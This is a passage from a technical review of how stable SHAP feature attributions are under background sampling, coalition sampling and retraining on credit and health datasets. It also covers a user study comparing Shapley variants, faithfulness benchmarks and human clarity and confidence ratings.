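*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested whether such noise changes the reasons a person receives. It used five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to a transformer (a type of neural network) designed for tables. For each model, it explained the same cases five times, each with a different background of 100 rows, and compared every pair of runs.

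The transformer had the highest rates of disagreement. With randomly chosen rows, its results were:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| US census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

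Here, the top three features count as different only if at least one of them was replaced, not if they only changed order. On Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset, the most important feature changed in 43% of comparisons, even though the model and the borrower stayed the same.

The attributions themselves changed very little. The study measured the change between two runs as the Euclidean distance between their attributions, and set the threshold at the distance expected if a total of 0.4 were randomly divided among the features. Almost no pair of runs exceeded that threshold on any dataset.

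However, the threshold of about 0.125 was lenient for the loan data. Only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so most predictions and attributions were probably small to begin with. Even so, the changes were small, as attributions based on 100 random rows differed from those based on the full training set by an average distance of only 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model.

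Whether this instability matters depends on how people use the result. A data scientist can treat attributions of 0.050 and 0.055 as a tie. But a lender that has to name the main reasons for a rejection must rank them, and the applicant may then try to fix whichever feature happened to come first.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. For one German Credit applicant, the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit, but no two of the five runs had the same top three features. Savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and credit history from third to eleventh. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

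Some of this noise came from sampling coalitions rather than from the background. German Credit has 16 features, which make 65,536 coalitions, and the software sampled at most 1,024 of them. Even with the full training set as background, explanations of the two neural networks still had different top three features in about 9% to 13% of comparisons under most of the sampling methods. On the diabetes data, where the software could evaluate every coalition, disagreement almost disappeared with the full background. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%.

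The study also tested backgrounds chosen by drawing rows evenly across the range of predictions, by k-means clustering (which replaces the data with representative points), and by the compression method from 2024. The compression method reduced disagreement about the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 43% to 32% but slightly increased it on the two smallest datasets.

K-means gave very similar attributions from run to run, but they were often far from those computed with the full training set. For a decision tree on the loan data, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-training-set explanation, compared with 6% for random rows. Clustering had changed the population each borrower was compared with. Stability across runs is therefore poor evidence that a summary is adequate. *EMS Coreset* (2026) uses a better check, which keeps the model fixed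 and compares attributions and base values from a 64-point summary with those from the full training set.

Conditional SHAP is also noisy when estimated by sampling. On the diabetes data, its top feature differed in 5% to 6% of comparisons, against 7% to 9% for marginal SHAP. The two methods used different amounts of sampling, so the lower rate does not show that conditioning makes attributions more stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* did not measure how far the conditional attributions were from the marginal ones, so its results do not show how much the definition itself changes attributions.

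Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Correlation between features makes the disagreement from retraining worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* estimates how far apart two features' true coefficients must be for their ranking to be stable across retrained models. The required gap was about 0.15 when the correlation was 0.5, 0.4 when it was 0.8, and 0.9 when it was 0.9.

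### Benchmark scores and human decisions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks could identify the variants that help people most. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, decided whether each case was a risk. The cases covered maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud.

The screen showed the model's score and, except in a control condition, the four largest attributions with short written reasons. The other conditions differed only in the Shapley variant used to compute the attributions. Participants also rated their confidence in each decision and how clear the explanation was.

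Two of the benchmarks work by removing or restoring features in order of importance. The deletion score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top features disappear, and lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly it becomes confident as they return, and higher is better. The last two columns are odds ratios, relative to the average explanation for clarity and to no explanation for confidence:

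| How missing features were filled in | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal, joint draws | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, separate draws | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
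| Altered cases with a different prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The variant with the best insertion score had the second-worst clarity rating. Separate draws were rated the clearest but tied for the lowest insertion score. When the researchers compared individual cases, allowing for difficulty and experience, none of the benchmarks they tested was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

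These benchmarks have the same problem as the faithfulness score. The deletion test must fill in the removed features, and how it does so may favour one variant over another.

No variant reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios ranged from 0.76 for joint draws to 1.19 for separate draws, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23, so the study was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Average values and altered cases raised confidence about as much as conditional draws did, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a risk of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. That concern is reasonable, but some of the extra confidence could have been justified, since the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

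The study excluded causal and manifold-based variants because they were too slow or needed assumptions that rarely suit live fraud systems. It also measured only the reviewers' decisions. A change in the top feature that makes no difference to a fraud analyst could still matter to a rejected applicant deciding what to change.
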